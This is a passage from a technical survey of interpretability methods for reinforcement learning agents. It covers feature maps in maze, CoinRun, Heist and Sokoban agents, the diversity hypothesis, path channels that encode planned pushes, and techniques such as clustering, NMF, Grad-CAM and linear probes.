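### A shallower layer with no visible cheese map

In the shallower layer they studied, Trim and Grayston saw several maps with strong activations near the mouse but none that singled out the cheese. Their two main explanations were that goal misgeneralisation might have led the network to ignore the cheese, because it always appeared in similar places during training, and that the maps might have been too coarse to show it.

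The strong form of the first explanation can't be right for the network with n = 5, because eleven of its later channels track the cheese and a later layer cannot recover information that an earlier layer has discarded. Trim and Grayston used a network from the same family but do not specify the size of its training region. The explanation is more plausible for n = 1, where the cheese was always in the same square and the agent could have earned every reward without detecting it. Mini and colleagues report that the networks with n = 1 and n = 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5×5 squares. Moving the cheese while watching the maps of those two networks would show whether they have cheese channels.

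Trim and Grayston's own saliency maps are also evidence against the idea that their network ignored the cheese. In one maze, the cheese slightly influenced the agent's choice of action. In another, the saliency map was bright near the cheese even though the agent moved away from it. Some information about the cheese must therefore have reached the output.

Low resolution is also an unlikely cause. Trim and Grayston's further suggestion fits the evidence better: the network needs several layers to combine the relevant information. The difference in method may matter just as much. Trim and Grayston describe looking for a distinct spot in the maps, whereas Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and watched for changes. Comparing the maps from Trim and Grayston's layer with and without cheese could reveal a response that is easy to overlook among the walls.

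Their mouse maps need a similar check. The mouse was in the top right corner, so a channel that responded to the corner would have looked much the same. It is also unclear what the bright region shows, because they describe it as the area around the cheese in the caption but around the mouse in the text. Moving the mouse elsewhere would show whether these channels follow it.

### A spot whose brightness gives a direction

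Near the end of the maze network, even a map with a clear spot can mislead. In July 2023, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined the last convolutional layer of the network that Mini and colleagues had studied. Its analysis started with two mazes that differed only in the position of one wall. The route from the mouse to the cheese began by going up in one maze and right in the other.

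Channel 121 differed strongly between the two mazes. Across eight mazes (these two and their rotations), its activations summed to 36.7 and 35.3 in the two where the route led up, and to between 1.4 and 10.4 in the rest. High activations appeared only around the mouse. The brightness of this spot indicates whether the mouse should go up, but someone who looked only at its position would probably call the channel a mouse detector. Scaling each map to its own range would remove this difference in brightness.

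Channel 73 works in almost the same way for going right. The table covers cases where its sum was above 30 and the mouse was at a fork between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner:

| Position of the cheese | Right led to the cheese | Right led to the corner | Mouse went right |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top right 5×5 squares | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| Elsewhere | 33% | 67% | 98% |

The label "go right to reach the cheese" would fit this channel very well in mazes like those in training but would usually be wrong in other mazes, although the channel remains a good predictor of the mouse's next move there. This difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because forks in the training-like mazes tend to be closer to the cheese and the corner, and the analysis did not correct for this.

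The two layers seem to represent different things. Channel 55 marks a place, which a viewer can compare with the picture of the maze, while channel 121 represents a recommended move, which has no recognisable shape. A deep map can therefore be hard to read even if the channel's role is simple.

### Why one CoinRun layer was readable

A 2020 analysis of the early-release CoinRun agent found most of its readable features in the third of its five convolutions. It labelled 16 activation patterns there, most of them close to a single channel. Nine labels describe parts of the terrain or boxes, such as the left end of a platform, a step or a tall wall. The others include coins, buzzsaws, and the player or an enemy moving right.

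This is partly because the receptive field in the third convolution covers an object and its immediate surroundings but not most of the screen. Earlier features mostly matched small arrangements of colour. Later ones seemed to respond to mixtures of several objects, which are hard to describe even if the agent uses them consistently.

Using 5 convolutions instead of 12 also seemed to help. (The standard IMPALA network has 15, so the researchers' figure of 12 probably counts only those in its residual blocks.) Features that identified objects were concentrated in one layer of the smaller network, whereas in the deeper one they were spread over several layers and mixed with less readable features.

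A deep network with residual connections may have no clean coin map in any single layer because it can build up the feature gradually. One layer may separate yellow from the background, another may add the curved edge, and a third may use the surroundings to rule out other yellow objects, while each passes on the earlier results. A shallow network without such connections has fewer layers to do the same work. The smaller CoinRun network still played well, failing about one level in 200 after some 2 billion time steps, but it seemed to need more copies of the game running in parallel to match the larger network's performance.

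Even in the readable layer, the labels are approximate. In one frame, the network falsely detected a coin in a curved yellow-brown background shape that happened to be next to a wall, and its estimated chance of completing the level rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step. In another, it falsely detected a buzzsaw where the player was crouching in grey-blue clothes against a mottled background, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. The researchers found these frames by searching for unusual errors in the value estimate. Frames like these show what a channel responds to besides the object in its label.

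### Channels with different meanings in different places

One feature in the third convolution responds strongly to coins, but also to one of the velocity squares in the top left corner of the screen. That square is white when the player is moving right at full speed. A spot in the top left of the map therefore indicates speed, while a spot further right indicates a coin.

A filter that matches a coin also responds to anything similar enough elsewhere on the screen. This causes little trouble for the agent because coins and the objects that resemble them never appear in the same position. The player is always in the middle of the screen, and coins never appear in the left half. The fully connected layers after the convolutions have separate weights for each position, so they can treat activations from the top left differently from those in other places.

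Suppose this channel peaks at 5 on the velocity square in a frame with no coin, and at 5 on a coin in another frame. The maximum is the same in both, so it doesn't show which frame contains a coin. A list of the patches that activate the channel most could be equally misleading if they all happened to show coins.

The researchers dealt with this by searching each position separately. For every cell of the map, they found the observation that activated that cell most strongly, limited how often they reused the same observation, and displayed the matching patch of the screen there. The resulting mosaic had white squares in the top left, coins on the right and very little in between. This works well for any game in which certain things, such as a score or a row of remaining lives, always appear in the same places.

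### The diversity hypothesis

The readable features were at the level of objects, which are also what CoinRun rearranges from level to level. The researchers thought the two were connected. Their diversity hypothesis is that a network usually develops readable features for one kind of thing, such as objects or small visual details, if and only if its training data vary enough in that respect. CoinRun varies little besides its layouts, so features for objects should be readable, and features for small visual details or the overall course of the game should be less readable.

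The reasoning behind the "only if" part is that an agent with few training levels can succeed by memorising them, so it does not need a general way to detect a buzzsaw. The "if" part is weaker, because a feature must also be useful for the task. The researchers did not expect variety to guarantee readable features, but they thought it would often be enough in practice.

To test the idea, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two models for each number of levels. Two researchers then independently scored eight features of every model on whether the feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table shows the share of features they judged interpretable and each model's performance on levels it had not trained on. The final column averages the four scores.

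| Training levels | New levels completed (model 1, model 2) | Model 1: rater 1, rater 2 | Model 2: rater 1, rater 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.8%, 64.1% | 52.5%, 8.75% | 15%, 3.75% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.0%, 67.6% | 22.5%, 8.75% | 13.75%, 6.25% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.9%, 73.5% | 11.25%, 10% | 15%, 21.25% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 89.9%, 90.4% | 45%, 26.25% | 23.75%, 45% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5%, 97.4% | 90%, 56.25% | 53.75%, 72.5% | 68% |
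| 30,000 | 98.7%, 98.9% | 75%, 90% | 90%, 83.75% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3%, 99.4% | 91.25%, 70% | 96.25%, 77.5% | 84% |

All 14 models completed more than 99% of their training levels, so poor play does not explain why some had unreadable features. The value estimate of an agent trained on 100 levels rose smoothly as it played, which suggests the agent had memorised how many time steps remained. The features behind this estimate focused on irrelevant background objects.

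The raters often disagreed. For one of the 100-level models, rater 1 judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and rater 2 only 8.75%. The average gap over the 14 models was 17 percentage points, and neither rater always gave the higher score. The raters evidently gave partial marks, because the scores come in steps of 1.25 points, whereas eight yes-or-no judgements would give steps of 12.5.

Despite this, the overall trend is clear. Every score for models trained on at least 30,000 levels was 70% or higher, and every score for those trained on 3,000 or fewer was 52.5% or lower. The finer details are less reliable. For example, the average falls from 20% at 100 levels to 13% at 300, but without rater 1's score of 52.5%, the average at 100 levels would be only 9%.

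The researchers acknowledged several flaws. The raters did not know how many levels each model had trained on, but they could partly infer it from the smoothness of the value estimate. The researchers also stopped collecting scores once the trend seemed clear, which introduces selection bias. They described the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as highly unproven.

Another problem is that the scoring criteria mix readability with whether the agent relies on sensible things. A channel that reliably detects one background shape would be easy to describe, but it would lose marks because background objects should not affect the value estimate. Agents that rely on sensible things can be expected to do better on new levels, so the scoring itself creates some of the link between readability and generalisation. Scoring "I can tell what this detects" separately from "this ought to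 matter" would make the result easier to interpret.

### The kind of variety matters

Even 100,000 levels do not distinguish the coin from the end wall if the two always appear together. The team that first moved the coin also tested the published CoinRun agent on levels with randomly placed coins, and the agent ran past the coins to the end of the level. When the team searched for features again using play from such levels, no feature responded to coins in every context, but several responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The team called these results inconclusive, but the results suggest that "coin" was a good label only for levels like those in training.

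Fairly small changes in training can alter an agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin far more reliably when it was randomly placed in just 2% of their training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere. The maze agents, by contrast, kept using location as a substitute for the cheese until the training region was quite large.

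These agents would allow a more precise test of the diversity hypothesis. If variety in the coin's position produces a general coin detector, the coin maps of agents trained on the same number of levels but with more varied positions should depend less on nearby walls. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) varies the cheese's position in its own version of the maze game, placing it at random with probability α and in a fixed corner otherwise. A researcher could raise α step by step and compare the maps.

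### Shared channels in a game with several targets

The closest later evidence comes from *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town. Its agent plays Heist, a Procgen game in which the player collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green and red, to unlock the way to a gem. The network has five convolutions, following the CoinRun design. It trained on unlimited levels and learned to play almost perfectly.

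Even with enough variety, an agent does not always develop a separate channel for each object. The study placed this agent in a T-shaped maze and recorded the same walk four times, each time with a different object at the target position, either one of the keys or the gem. In the deeper convolutions, the same channels were active for all four objects, but their average activation differed from object to object. These averages rose and fell almost in parallel during the walk, with correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in another.

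The correlations are high partly because the agent took the same path in each test. The differences in level are more informative, but a viewer would need a shared colour scale to see them. Without one, the maps for a blue key and a gem could look similar. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into simpler parts, did not produce separate features for the objects either.

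In the first convolution, by contrast, five channels could each identify the blue key with more than 90% accuracy, five could identify the red key and three the gem. The keys differ in colour, so a filter that matches a colour may be enough to identify them. In this agent, channels for single objects appeared early and channels shared between objects came later, whereas the maze agent's clearest cheese channels were halfway through the network.

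This counts against a simple version of the diversity hypothesis, in which more levels produce one readable channel per object. It is not a direct test, because there was no comparison with agents trained on fewer levels. The small network failed to learn the game on the usual few hundred levels. The layouts varied during training but the order of the keys never changed, so the agent may have had little reason to represent the blue key separately from the stage of the game when it needs that key.

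One deep channel does seem to follow that stage. In channel 18 of the last convolution, strongly negative regions covered the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. As the agent collected each object, the region around it rose to nearly zero, and the channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over the game. A map drawn after a ReLU would not have shown this pattern.

How much of this change reaches the next layer depends on whether a ReLU or L2 pooling directly follows the convolution. The pattern appeared in networks saved at different points in training, but the details of individual channels changed, so channel 18 may have a different role in another saved version of the same agent.

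## Maps that hold a plan in a Sokoban agent

A Sokoban agent's maps are far more specific than those from the Heist agent's last convolution, which gave a rough picture of where the agent still had to go. Some channels can mark, 50 moves in advance, the squares from which the Sokoban agent will push a box, with separate channels for up, down, left and right. This is the strongest case so far for reading single channels directly, because researchers looked at every channel in the network's three memory layers and then tested the labels they assigned by changing the activations.

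### A network with one cell per square

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced the agent's design, a deep repeated ConvLSTM. The network has no built-in model of the game's rules and no search procedure, but it behaves as if it plans ahead. For example, it solves more levels if it can process the first observation several times before moving. In one trained copy, six of these "thinking steps" raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved from 76.6% to 81.3%.

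An LSTM is a recurrent layer with learned gates that control what it keeps in memory. In a ConvLSTM, the gates use convolutions, so the memory is a stack of maps. The Sokoban network has three ConvLSTM layers with 32 channels each. It runs all three layers three times per move, and each run is called a tick. The third layer's output feeds the first layer on the next tick, which gives nine layers of computation before each move. The memory carries over to the next move. After the last tick, the network flattens the third layer's maps and passes them to ordinary layers that produce the policy and the value function.

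Each cell of a map corresponds to one square of the game, because the observation has one position per square and the maps never shrink. They keep their size because the 3×3 filters have a stride of 1 and one cell of padding on each side. The network also computes each map's mean and maximum, but only as an extra input that spreads information quickly across the board.

The activations in these maps lie between −1 and 1. No ReLU removes the negative ones, which turn out to matter a great deal.

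### Decoding planned moves with probes

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to look for a plan in one of these networks. For every square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which direction. Each prediction was up, down, left, right or never.

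The smallest probes received only the 32 activations at the square in question, so they had 32 × 5 = 160 weights. Larger probes received the surrounding 3×3 patch. Baseline probes received the same squares of the observation instead of the activations. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 games on other levels.

Because the answer for most squares is "never", plain accuracy would be misleading. The F1 score for an answer balances how many of the probe's predictions are right against how many of the real cases it finds. Macro F1 averages the scores for the five answers, so the rare ones count as much as "never". These are the averages for the second layer (box pushes) and the third (agent moves):

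| Prediction | Squares the probe receives | From the agent's activations | From the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushes | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box pushes | 3×3 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Agent moves | 1 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent moves | 3×3 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The extra squares help the baseline probes a lot but the others only a little, so the network stores the plan for a square mostly at that square. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on an entire layer to predict the agent's action 1 to 10 moves ahead. These did only moderately better than the baseline. The plan seems to be more like arrows on a map than a list of moves, which is why drawing it works so well.

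To test whether the agent uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one. They added the probe's "never" pattern to squares on the short route and a direction pattern at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, edits to the agent's path succeeded in 90% to 99% of 200 levels, and edits to a box's path in 56% to 81%. Random patterns of similar size succeeded on average in about 30% of levels for the agent's path and 4% to 32% for a box's path.

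Redirecting a box is harder in ordinary levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own network of the same design and tested similar probes on a difficult set of levels. Edits to the box's direction succeeded 49.3% of the time on average. The agent tended not to follow an edit that would trap the box, so they also measured how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, which was 82.5% of the time. Edits to the agent's own direction succeeded 7.1% of the time on average, and at least one alternative worked 20.7% of the time.

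### Labels for 96 channels

A probe can combine all the channels, so its success does not show whether any single channel is readable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network by hand in *Interpreting learned search*, the first version of their paper on path channels. In a path channel, a strong activation on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in the channel's direction.

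| Group | What the maps mark | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares that the agent will leave in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action, local | The next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Next action, pooled | The next move, across the whole map | 4 |
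| Entities | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Nothing that the researchers could identify | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Of the 96 channels, 29 mix directions and 21 have no label, so fewer than half have a simple meaning of their own. The unlabelled channels probably still carry some information about the plan. When the researchers predicted their activations from the objects on the board, the correlation was 0.16, and adding the agent's future moves raised it to 0.40. For box-movement channels, the same step raised it from 0.21 to 0.66.

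Some box and agent channels hold moves for the near future, and others hold later ones. This is useful when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. If the first box will leave to the right and the second will later leave downwards, a short-term channel marks the first move and a long-term channel marks the second. After the first box has gone, the second move appears in a short-term channel too. Two direction channels can therefore be active on the same square without contradicting each other.

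Taufeeque and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the channels predict moves. AUC is the probability that a channel is more active on a random square where the move will happen than on a random square where it will not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Time until the move | Channels | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Next move | Several short-term channels | Above 0.99 |
| Up to 10 moves | Short-term box channels | Above 0.95 |
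| About 10 to 50 moves | Long-term channels | Approaching or above 0.95 |

These scores are high, but a board has far more squares without a future push than with one, so a channel with an AUC of 0.95 can still be active on several wrong squares.

Most maps also need the offset correction that Taufeeque and colleagues made before drawing them. Their appendix lists offsets for 71 of the 96 channels. Nearly all are one square up, left or both, and only one is downward.

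The sign of the values also varies between channels. In the second layer, channel 13 marks future pushes to the right with positive values, but channel 17 marks future downward pushes with negative ones. (The paper numbers channels from zero.) An image that shows every negative value as black would hide all the pushes marked in channel 17.

### Evidence for the labels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the plan is carried from move to move in the path channels or elsewhere. For a group of channels, they replaced the memory with what the network would have computed from the previous observation alone, starting from an empty memory. This ablation removes older information but leaves recent computation in place. Ablating the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of that gap could have come from ablating more channels, so they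 also ablated 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most of the lasting plan, though the 10.5% drop means that the others also hold something useful.

A second test used the labels to try to change the agent's next move, on 10,000 moves from ordinary levels. An edit counted as a success if it could produce at least one alternative move, so the comparison uses the higher of the 2024 figures.

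| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, pooled | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, local | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe from 2024 | 82.5% |
| Agent probe from 2024 | 20.7% |

The next-action channels come just before the output, so their scores are unsurprising. The hand-labelled channels did about as well as the probe for boxes, with overlapping margins of error, and much better for the agent's own movement. The 53.2% score for movement is probably an underestimate, because those channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test also included moves when it was pushing one.

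Hand labels from one network could reflect an accident of training, so the researchers trained four more networks from different random starting weights and labelled their channels automatically, requiring an AUC above 0.95. The program found 21 to 28 box-movement channels and 6 to 8 agent-movement channels in each network, with both short-term and long-term ones in all four. Automatic labelling is looser than hand labelling. In the original network, it assigned 31 channels to box movement, compared with 20 by hand. The counts are therefore rough, but path channels evidently recur in networks of this design.

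### A plan growing on a small level

In the level below, A is the agent, B is a box and T is the target. The box can go right into a dead end, or down and then right to the target. An arrow marks a future push in that direction, and an asterisk marks a square with both right and down arrows. Minus signs mark negative values in the box-right channel. The drawing simplifies the process and uses corrected positions and signs.

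```
level         start         extended      pruned
########      ########      ########      ########
#..#####      #..#####      #..#####      #..#####
#AB...##      #A*...##      #A*>>>##      #Av---##
#..#####      #..#####      #.v#####      #.v#####
#.....T#      #....>T#      #.>>>>T#      #.>>>>T#
########      ########      ########      ########
```

The first filters activate path channels on the box's square and next to the target. Other filters then extend each path by one square per convolution, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Bush and colleagues saw the same two-way growth in the plans their probes decoded.

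The filters that continue a path in a straight line are stronger than those that start a turn, so the path usually turns only when something blocks it. Negative contributions stop the path at walls and targets.

The same filters also prune the plan. In the dead end, they carry negative values from the wall back towards the box, which weakens the planned push to the right. Channels for different directions also inhibit one another on the same square, so the planned downward push soon suppresses what remains of the rightward one. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights behind this inhibition to zero in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

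These made-up activations show the pruning in the box-right channel:

| Stage | Box's square | Corridor 1 | Corridor 2 | Corridor 3 | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path reaches the wall | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Negative values spread | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Path has gone | 0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

On a greyscale from 0 to 1 that clips negative values to black, the path gets shorter and disappears for no visible reason. The wall is black from the beginning, and a pruned square at −0.3 looks the same as a square at 0 that the path never reached. A diverging colormap from −1 to 1 shows negative values in a second colour, which appears at the wall and moves towards the box.

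Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed the cause in a larger level, where a path growing backwards from the target had run into a wall. When they made the negative values near the wall positive, the network's plan went straight through it. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which a plan's activation had fallen by more than half just after a neighbouring square became negative. Removing the negative value prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. The network also uses negative values in short-term channels to choose between directions and avoid trapping boxes, which may explain the lower figure.

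The path with the highest activation is not always the shortest. The researchers gave the network two partly finished routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The longer route reached the target with a higher activation, and the network kept it. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, the network kept the shorter one. The paper compares these activations to a value function, which is reasonable because they determine which path the network keeps. However, they do not measure a route's length, so they are a poor guide to its quality.

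A plan also takes time to form, and the agent sometimes walks in circles before it touches a box. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that the decoded plan improved faster during these detours than at other times. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early detours. A map from the first move may therefore show an unfinished plan. Maps can also change between ticks within a single move, so a caption should give the tick as well as the layer and channel.

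### Why these maps are so readable

Sokoban suits this kind of map unusually well. The board is a grid, and the rules are the same on every square. A push moves a box to a neighbouring square, just as a small filter moves an activation to a neighbouring cell. Because there are only four directions, using a separate channel for each is a natural solution. The network has about 1.3 million parameters, but only 96 channels, so people can inspect every channel.

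Running the same layers repeatedly may also help. Bush and colleagues could decode the plan from every layer of the network with three layers and three ticks. In a version with nine layers and one tick, plans for boxes were clear only in layers 6 to 8. The nine-layer version was trained less, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

The mechanism also works on somewhat larger levels, but paths fade after 10 to 15 squares, and the original network fails on zigzag levels larger than 15×15. A fix based on the maps, multiplying the weights that maintain and update the network's memory by 1.2, strengthened the paths enough for the network to solve levels up to 25×25. Larger increases could make the activations chaotic.

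Some of the agent's behaviour remains unexplained. It sometimes switches between boxes partway through a plan, and moving the agent by one square can change which plan it follows.

Other networks show signs of similar processes. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, which covers an early experiment that led to the Sokoban research, describes a network that solves mazes by spreading negative values from dead ends. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planned moves in a Sokoban agent with 24 residual blocks and no memory. Its plans for boxes were easiest to decode around layer 10, and its plans for its own movement around layer 16. This evidence comes from probes, so it does not show that single channels in the agent are readable.

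Bush and colleagues also trained the three-layer, three-tick design on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They found little sign of the direction code from Sokoban. The maps have one cell per square. Single-cell probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 moves, but probes that also predicted its direction worked much better when they read a 3×3 patch. The agent may spread the direction over neighbouring cells or may not represent it at all.

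## Combining channels when single maps are unclear

In the best-studied Sokoban agent, one map can be enough to find a planned push, but in most agents single channels are harder to interpret. The next convolution takes a weighted sum of all of a layer's channels, so a feature such as coins generally doesn't need its own channel. The information may exist only as a pattern across several channels, as it does for the cheese in the maze agent's first layer.

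Suppose that two channels both respond to coins and saws, and that both respond more strongly against a darker background:

| Background | Coin (channel A, channel B) | Saw (channel A, channel B) |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Medium | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Dark | 6, 5 | 5, 6 |

In either map, a bright cell could be a coin or a saw, and no threshold on a single channel classifies more than four of the six objects correctly. Subtracting B from A gives 1 for every coin and −1 for every saw. A researcher can plot this difference as a single map, but must first find the right combination.

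### Clustering the positions in a layer

Trim and Grayston treat each position in a layer as a single point, with one coordinate per channel. The maze agent's first convolution has 64 channels of 64×64 cells, which gives 4,096 points with 64 coordinates each. They compare the channels to the blocks in block printing, each of which adds one colour to a picture. In the input image, the red, green and blue values fall into four groups: dark brown, light brown, yellow and grey. These groups are hard to recognise when each colour channel is shown separately but obvious in the combined image.

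A clustering algorithm gives each point a group number. Trim and Grayston tried hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups, and k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. They then used two tools of their own, PixCol and NDSP. PixCol shows the layer as an image beside an earlier layer for comparison, and the user gives each group a colour and a label. NDSP shows the points in a rotating scatter plot, which the user can use to find and correct mistakes in the grouping.

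In the first layer, every group corresponded to the mouse, the cheese, a straight path or a corner. The mouse and cheese, which no single map had isolated, appeared as points far from the rest. The mouse's points were also far from one another, so hierarchical clustering put each in its own group and k-means scattered them among unrelated groups. Trim and Grayston recognised these points by checking their positions against the input.

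Each type of corner formed exactly four groups. Trim and Grayston suggest that this may be because a 3×3 filter sees a corner from four places. The geometry is consistent with this, since the point of a corner can fall between the pixels of a 3×3 patch in two places horizontally and two vertically, giving four different patches. The same four groups would probably appear in a network with random weights, because similar patches get similar activations whatever the filters are. One type of corner had fewer groups at first, and Trim and Grayston split a group by hand after noticing that this type broke the pattern. The split looked justified in the scatter plot, but the pattern of four groups is partly a result of their looking for it.

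In the next convolution they examined, which follows a pooling step, the area associated with the mouse was larger. They wondered whether the network was starting to spread "mouse goes right" and "mouse goes up" along different paths. A simpler explanation is that each cell now has a receptive field 9 pixels wide, or about three and a half maze squares, so the mouse affects more cells. Spreading along paths would stop at walls, so a researcher could test for it by adding a wall next to the mouse.

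The method failed in the layer with the cheese channels, halfway through the network, where hierarchical clustering put most of the 256 cells in one group and each of the others in its own group. One likely reason is that the receptive fields are large, so hardly any two cells receive the same input. The distance between two cells' activations also changes little when a fact affects only a few of the 128 channels. Suppose the cheese raises one channel by 5 while the other 127 vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Two ordinary cells are then typically about 15.9 apart, and a cell with cheese is only about 16.7 from an ordinary one.

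Clustering can also find the wrong distinction, even in a simple case. In the coin and saw example, each coin's nearest neighbour is the saw on the same background, so the algorithm would form three groups by background, each with one coin and one saw.

Other researchers cluster whole frames, which shows what kinds of situation an agent distinguishes but not where anything is on the screen. They often use t-SNE, which arranges points with many coordinates on a flat plot. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, found that halving the number of CoinRun frames or changing the random seed drastically rearranged such a plot. Their alternative, which trains together with the agent, was stable, but it also pulls points in the same cluster closer together, so the clusters look neat partly because of the method.

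### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) describes each position as a sum of a few recurring patterns, instead of assigning it to one group. The researchers who analysed the early-release CoinRun agent in 2020 took a few thousand observations from its play and built a matrix V with one row for each position in each observation and one column for each channel. NMF looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

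V ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a pattern across the channels, and each row of W gives the amount of each pattern present at one position. Suppose the patterns for a coin and a saw across three channels are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). The third channel alone can't distinguish a coin from a saw, because its value is the same in both patterns. A position with activations (1, 0, 0.5) contains half the coin pattern, and one with (2, 3, 2) contains both patterns in full.

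Each column of W, reshaped to match the screen, is a feature map for one pattern. Most patterns in CoinRun's third convolution were close to a single channel, so NMF mainly served to choose among the 32 channels. Once the right channels were known, their individual maps would have been nearly as informative.

The researchers found NMF more useful on attributions than on activations. An attribution estimates how much each activation contributed to an output, here the value estimate. If a channel for background shapes is at 50 but later layers ignore it, its attribution is zero. They used integrated gradients, a method that scales all of a layer's activations a up from zero and adds up the effects along the way:

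attribution = a × (average gradient of the value estimate at αa, for α from 0 to 1)

Each activation is multiplied separately. In practice, the gradient is an average over ten steps. The attributions add up to the difference between the actual value estimate and the estimate with the whole layer set to zero.

Attributions can be negative, which NMF does not allow, so the researchers put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. They gave each resulting pattern a colour and drew two overlays on the game, one for contributions that raised the value estimate and one for those that lowered it. In an example with four patterns, the colours stood for buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the player or an enemy moving right.

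In that example, the ten largest combinations of position and pattern accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution. They appear as tiny spots that are easy to miss, so the full display spreads each one over its neighbours. A larger coloured area therefore means a stronger contribution, not a larger object.

The sign can also mislead. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points at the end of a level, where there is always both a coin and a long wall. A network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The wall looks bad for the agent in the second network, although both networks give the same estimate.

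The choice of frames also affects which patterns NMF finds. When the team that had moved the coin repeated the analysis, it used the altered levels both to find the patterns and to calculate the attributions. One of the CoinRun researchers pointed out that a coin pattern might have contributed to the value estimate, but too weakly for NMF to select it. Finding the patterns on ordinary levels and measuring them on the altered ones would show whether the coin pattern was missing or just weak.

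### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) combines all the channels of a layer into a single map for one output. Luo, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, applied it to a simulated drone that could move left, forward or right to collect cubes. For an action a and an image s, the weight of channel k is the average effect of its activations on the action's probability π(a|s):

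αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂π(a|s)/∂Aₖ(i,j)

Here Aₖ(i,j) is the activation at row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the map. The final map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

Suppose channel A has an activation of 4 on a cube to the left, channel B has an activation of 5 on a cube to the right, and both are zero elsewhere. If their weights for "left" are 0.05 and −0.02, the weighted sum is 0.2 at the left cube and −0.1 at the right one. The map shows only the left cube, and seeing the right cube's effect would take a second map for "right".

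In a well-trained drone, the nearest cube was the brightest part of a map for "right", and the next cube was the second brightest. In a drone that had learned only to go forward and right, the maps emphasised the horizon, and a cube on the left produced no response for "left". These maps helped diagnose a failure already visible in the drone's behaviour.

Averaging gradients over positions can hide a channel's effect in games where that effect varies by location. If a coin channel raises the probability of "right" by 0.3 per unit on one side of the screen and lowers it by 0.3 on the other, the average gradient can be zero and the coin disappears from the map. This is a realistic risk in CoinRun, where velocity squares and coins activate the same channel. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels avoids the problem.

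Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, drew Grad-CAM maps for five CoinRun agents at five points in training. One agent received an extra reward for encountering things it could not predict, and its maps came to focus on platform edges and collectable objects. A deep Q-network's maps stayed diffuse. Pandev judged the maps by eye after a million training steps on ten levels. The deep Q-network's rewards had stayed low, so its maps may be diffuse simply because it had learned little.

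### Linear probes

A linear probe is trained to detect one fact that the researcher has chosen, whereas clustering and NMF find whatever patterns are common. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) gives the formula z = Wh + b, where h is a list of activations and z contains a score for each possible answer. Training adjusts W and b on labelled examples. In the coin and saw example, a probe could learn the weights 1 and −1 and make no mistakes.

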